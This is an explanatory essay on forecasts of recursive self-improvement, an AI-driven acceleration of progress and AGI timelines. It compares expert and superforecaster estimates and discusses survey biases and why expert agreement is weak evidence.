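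In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. About a quarter thought such systems already existed, so respondents probably had quite different systems in mind.

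### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) published a pilot study in August 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and scores their accuracy. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting competitions.

They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. For example, effective compute grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

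This is a demanding test, because the two years would have to begin by the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 were twice as fast as in the earlier period, it would have to be four times as fast in 2028. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026 would not be enough, although METR used a different measure and baseline.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
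| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. When asked to assume that AI could complete such projects, the superforecasters more than doubled their median forecast, while the experts' median hardly moved. There were only eight experts, however, and individuals can change their forecasts a lot without moving the median. The two groups differed more when asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

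The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The two groups' estimates for these events remained far apart even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration, because both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. For example, if acceleration doubled every estimate, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%.

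The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided about whether the acceleration implied AGI, and thought technical and physical barriers, or human intervention, would prevent the extreme events. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about what fast-improving AI could do to the physical world. An economic boom could also double energy use, so the experts' high figures are not estimates of accidental harm.

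### Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has AI go from superhuman coding to superintelligence within a year. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, at one point had a median AGI date of around 2031.

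The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder. Two people with the same expectations could therefore give different dates, such as 2029 for superhuman coding and 2050 for the last profession.

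The AI Futures Project also relies more directly on the trend in time horizons. In April 2026 its researchers estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, so it would have to double seven times to reach one working year (about 2,000 hours). That would happen by summer 2028 if it doubles every four months, or by spring 2030 if it doubles every seven months, as an older estimate suggested. The choice of trend accounts for only about two years of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the definition of AGI and from doubts about whether success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to other work.

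The institute's condition makes its date look earlier than it otherwise would. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance of AGI by then is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

An unconditional median would therefore be later than 2050, and further from Lifland's date. This is only approximate, because medians of separate questions may not combine exactly.

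These dates do not determine how sudden the change would be. AGI could arrive in 2031 as the first stage of a long, gradual rise, or in 2050 after twenty years of slow progress and then an explosion in capability.

### The paper of 28 September 2026

In a September paper on automating AI research, Chan and 21 colleagues consider AI "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years. A tentative extrapolation of the length of tasks AI can complete suggests that by mid-2028 it could carry out research projects that take people months. They say an intelligence explosion could follow, which would make AI's rise sudden, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

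They illustrate how fast it might be using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. If software now takes 4.5 months to double in efficiency and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, then after nine doublings, or

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. Whitfill and Wu's model rules this out, because larger teams duplicate some of their work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, with the same returns to research of about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

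Besides the uncertainty in those estimates, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would limit the pace, and no data on which tasks will resist automation. They also doubt that even generally superhuman AI would necessarily speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They say humans "could" lose control, with human extinction as the extreme case.

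Some of the authors work for companies that benefit when investors believe AI will soon be far more powerful: Pachocki for OpenAI, Jack Clark for Anthropic and Eric Horvitz for Microsoft. But the paper asks governments to consider mandatory reporting and outside audits, which would cost those companies money and expose their research to scrutiny. Other authors work for organisations devoted to AI risk, which attract more support when people take the risk seriously. Davidson and Eth also wrote some of the growth models on which the paper relies, so their signatures don't independently confirm those models.

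### How earlier forecasts have done

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. By late 2024, they had moved that date to 2042. Such large revisions in one direction suggest that the early dates were too late, although nobody can check until such machines exist. Researchers had been too optimistic about narrower tasks, however. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023, researchers had moved their expected dates later for 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also covered.

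More recent forecasts have tended to predict slower AI progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Some predictions of faster change have failed too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's late-2024 forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. When that deadline passed, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the time, succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that prediction still has a year to run.

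According to thezvi, METR's November report on Anthropic led many forecasters to expect faster progress. He puts METR's estimate several months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. His range overlaps with the bottom of METR's, so the report is evidence against his forecast but doesn't refute it. thezvi changed his view only slightly, because he had already expected something similar.

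Paul Christiano, who had long argued that takeoff would probably be gradual, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

When Epoch AI compared predictions about AI in 2025 with what happened, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. You can't tell whose long-term view to trust from their short-term accuracy, because both groups can be right about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

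### Why agreement among experts is weak evidence

Surveys can misrepresent the field they sample. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. If 30% of all researchers were seriously worried about AI, and 15% of the worried and 7.9% of the others replied, the response rate would be 10%, but worried researchers would make up 45% of the sample. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about who took part, but nobody knows the opinions of those who did not reply. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less and are probably underrepresented.

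Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a version of the extinction question, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys.

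Question wording also changes the answers. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing gave dates about 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date was 2042 for machines that could do every task and 2098 for machines that could do every occupation, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If rewording can move a forecast by 56 years, a five-year change between surveys is not very informative.

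Even a large and representative sample may contain little independent information, because experts read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, and all the errors have the same spread, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,580 researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about ten.

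*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an experiment in which 241 models from 33 developers were asked about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models probably agreed because they had learned from similar text, including reports of expert surveys.

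Forecasters normally measure their reliability by making many predictions and counting how often they are right. This works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 18% chance and another gives it 0.5%, roughly the two groups' estimates in the pilot study. If the event does not happen, that favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.995/0.82, or about 1.2. About sixteen independent events of this kind would all have to fail to happen to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. Nobody can collect such a record for an intelligence explosion or human extinction.
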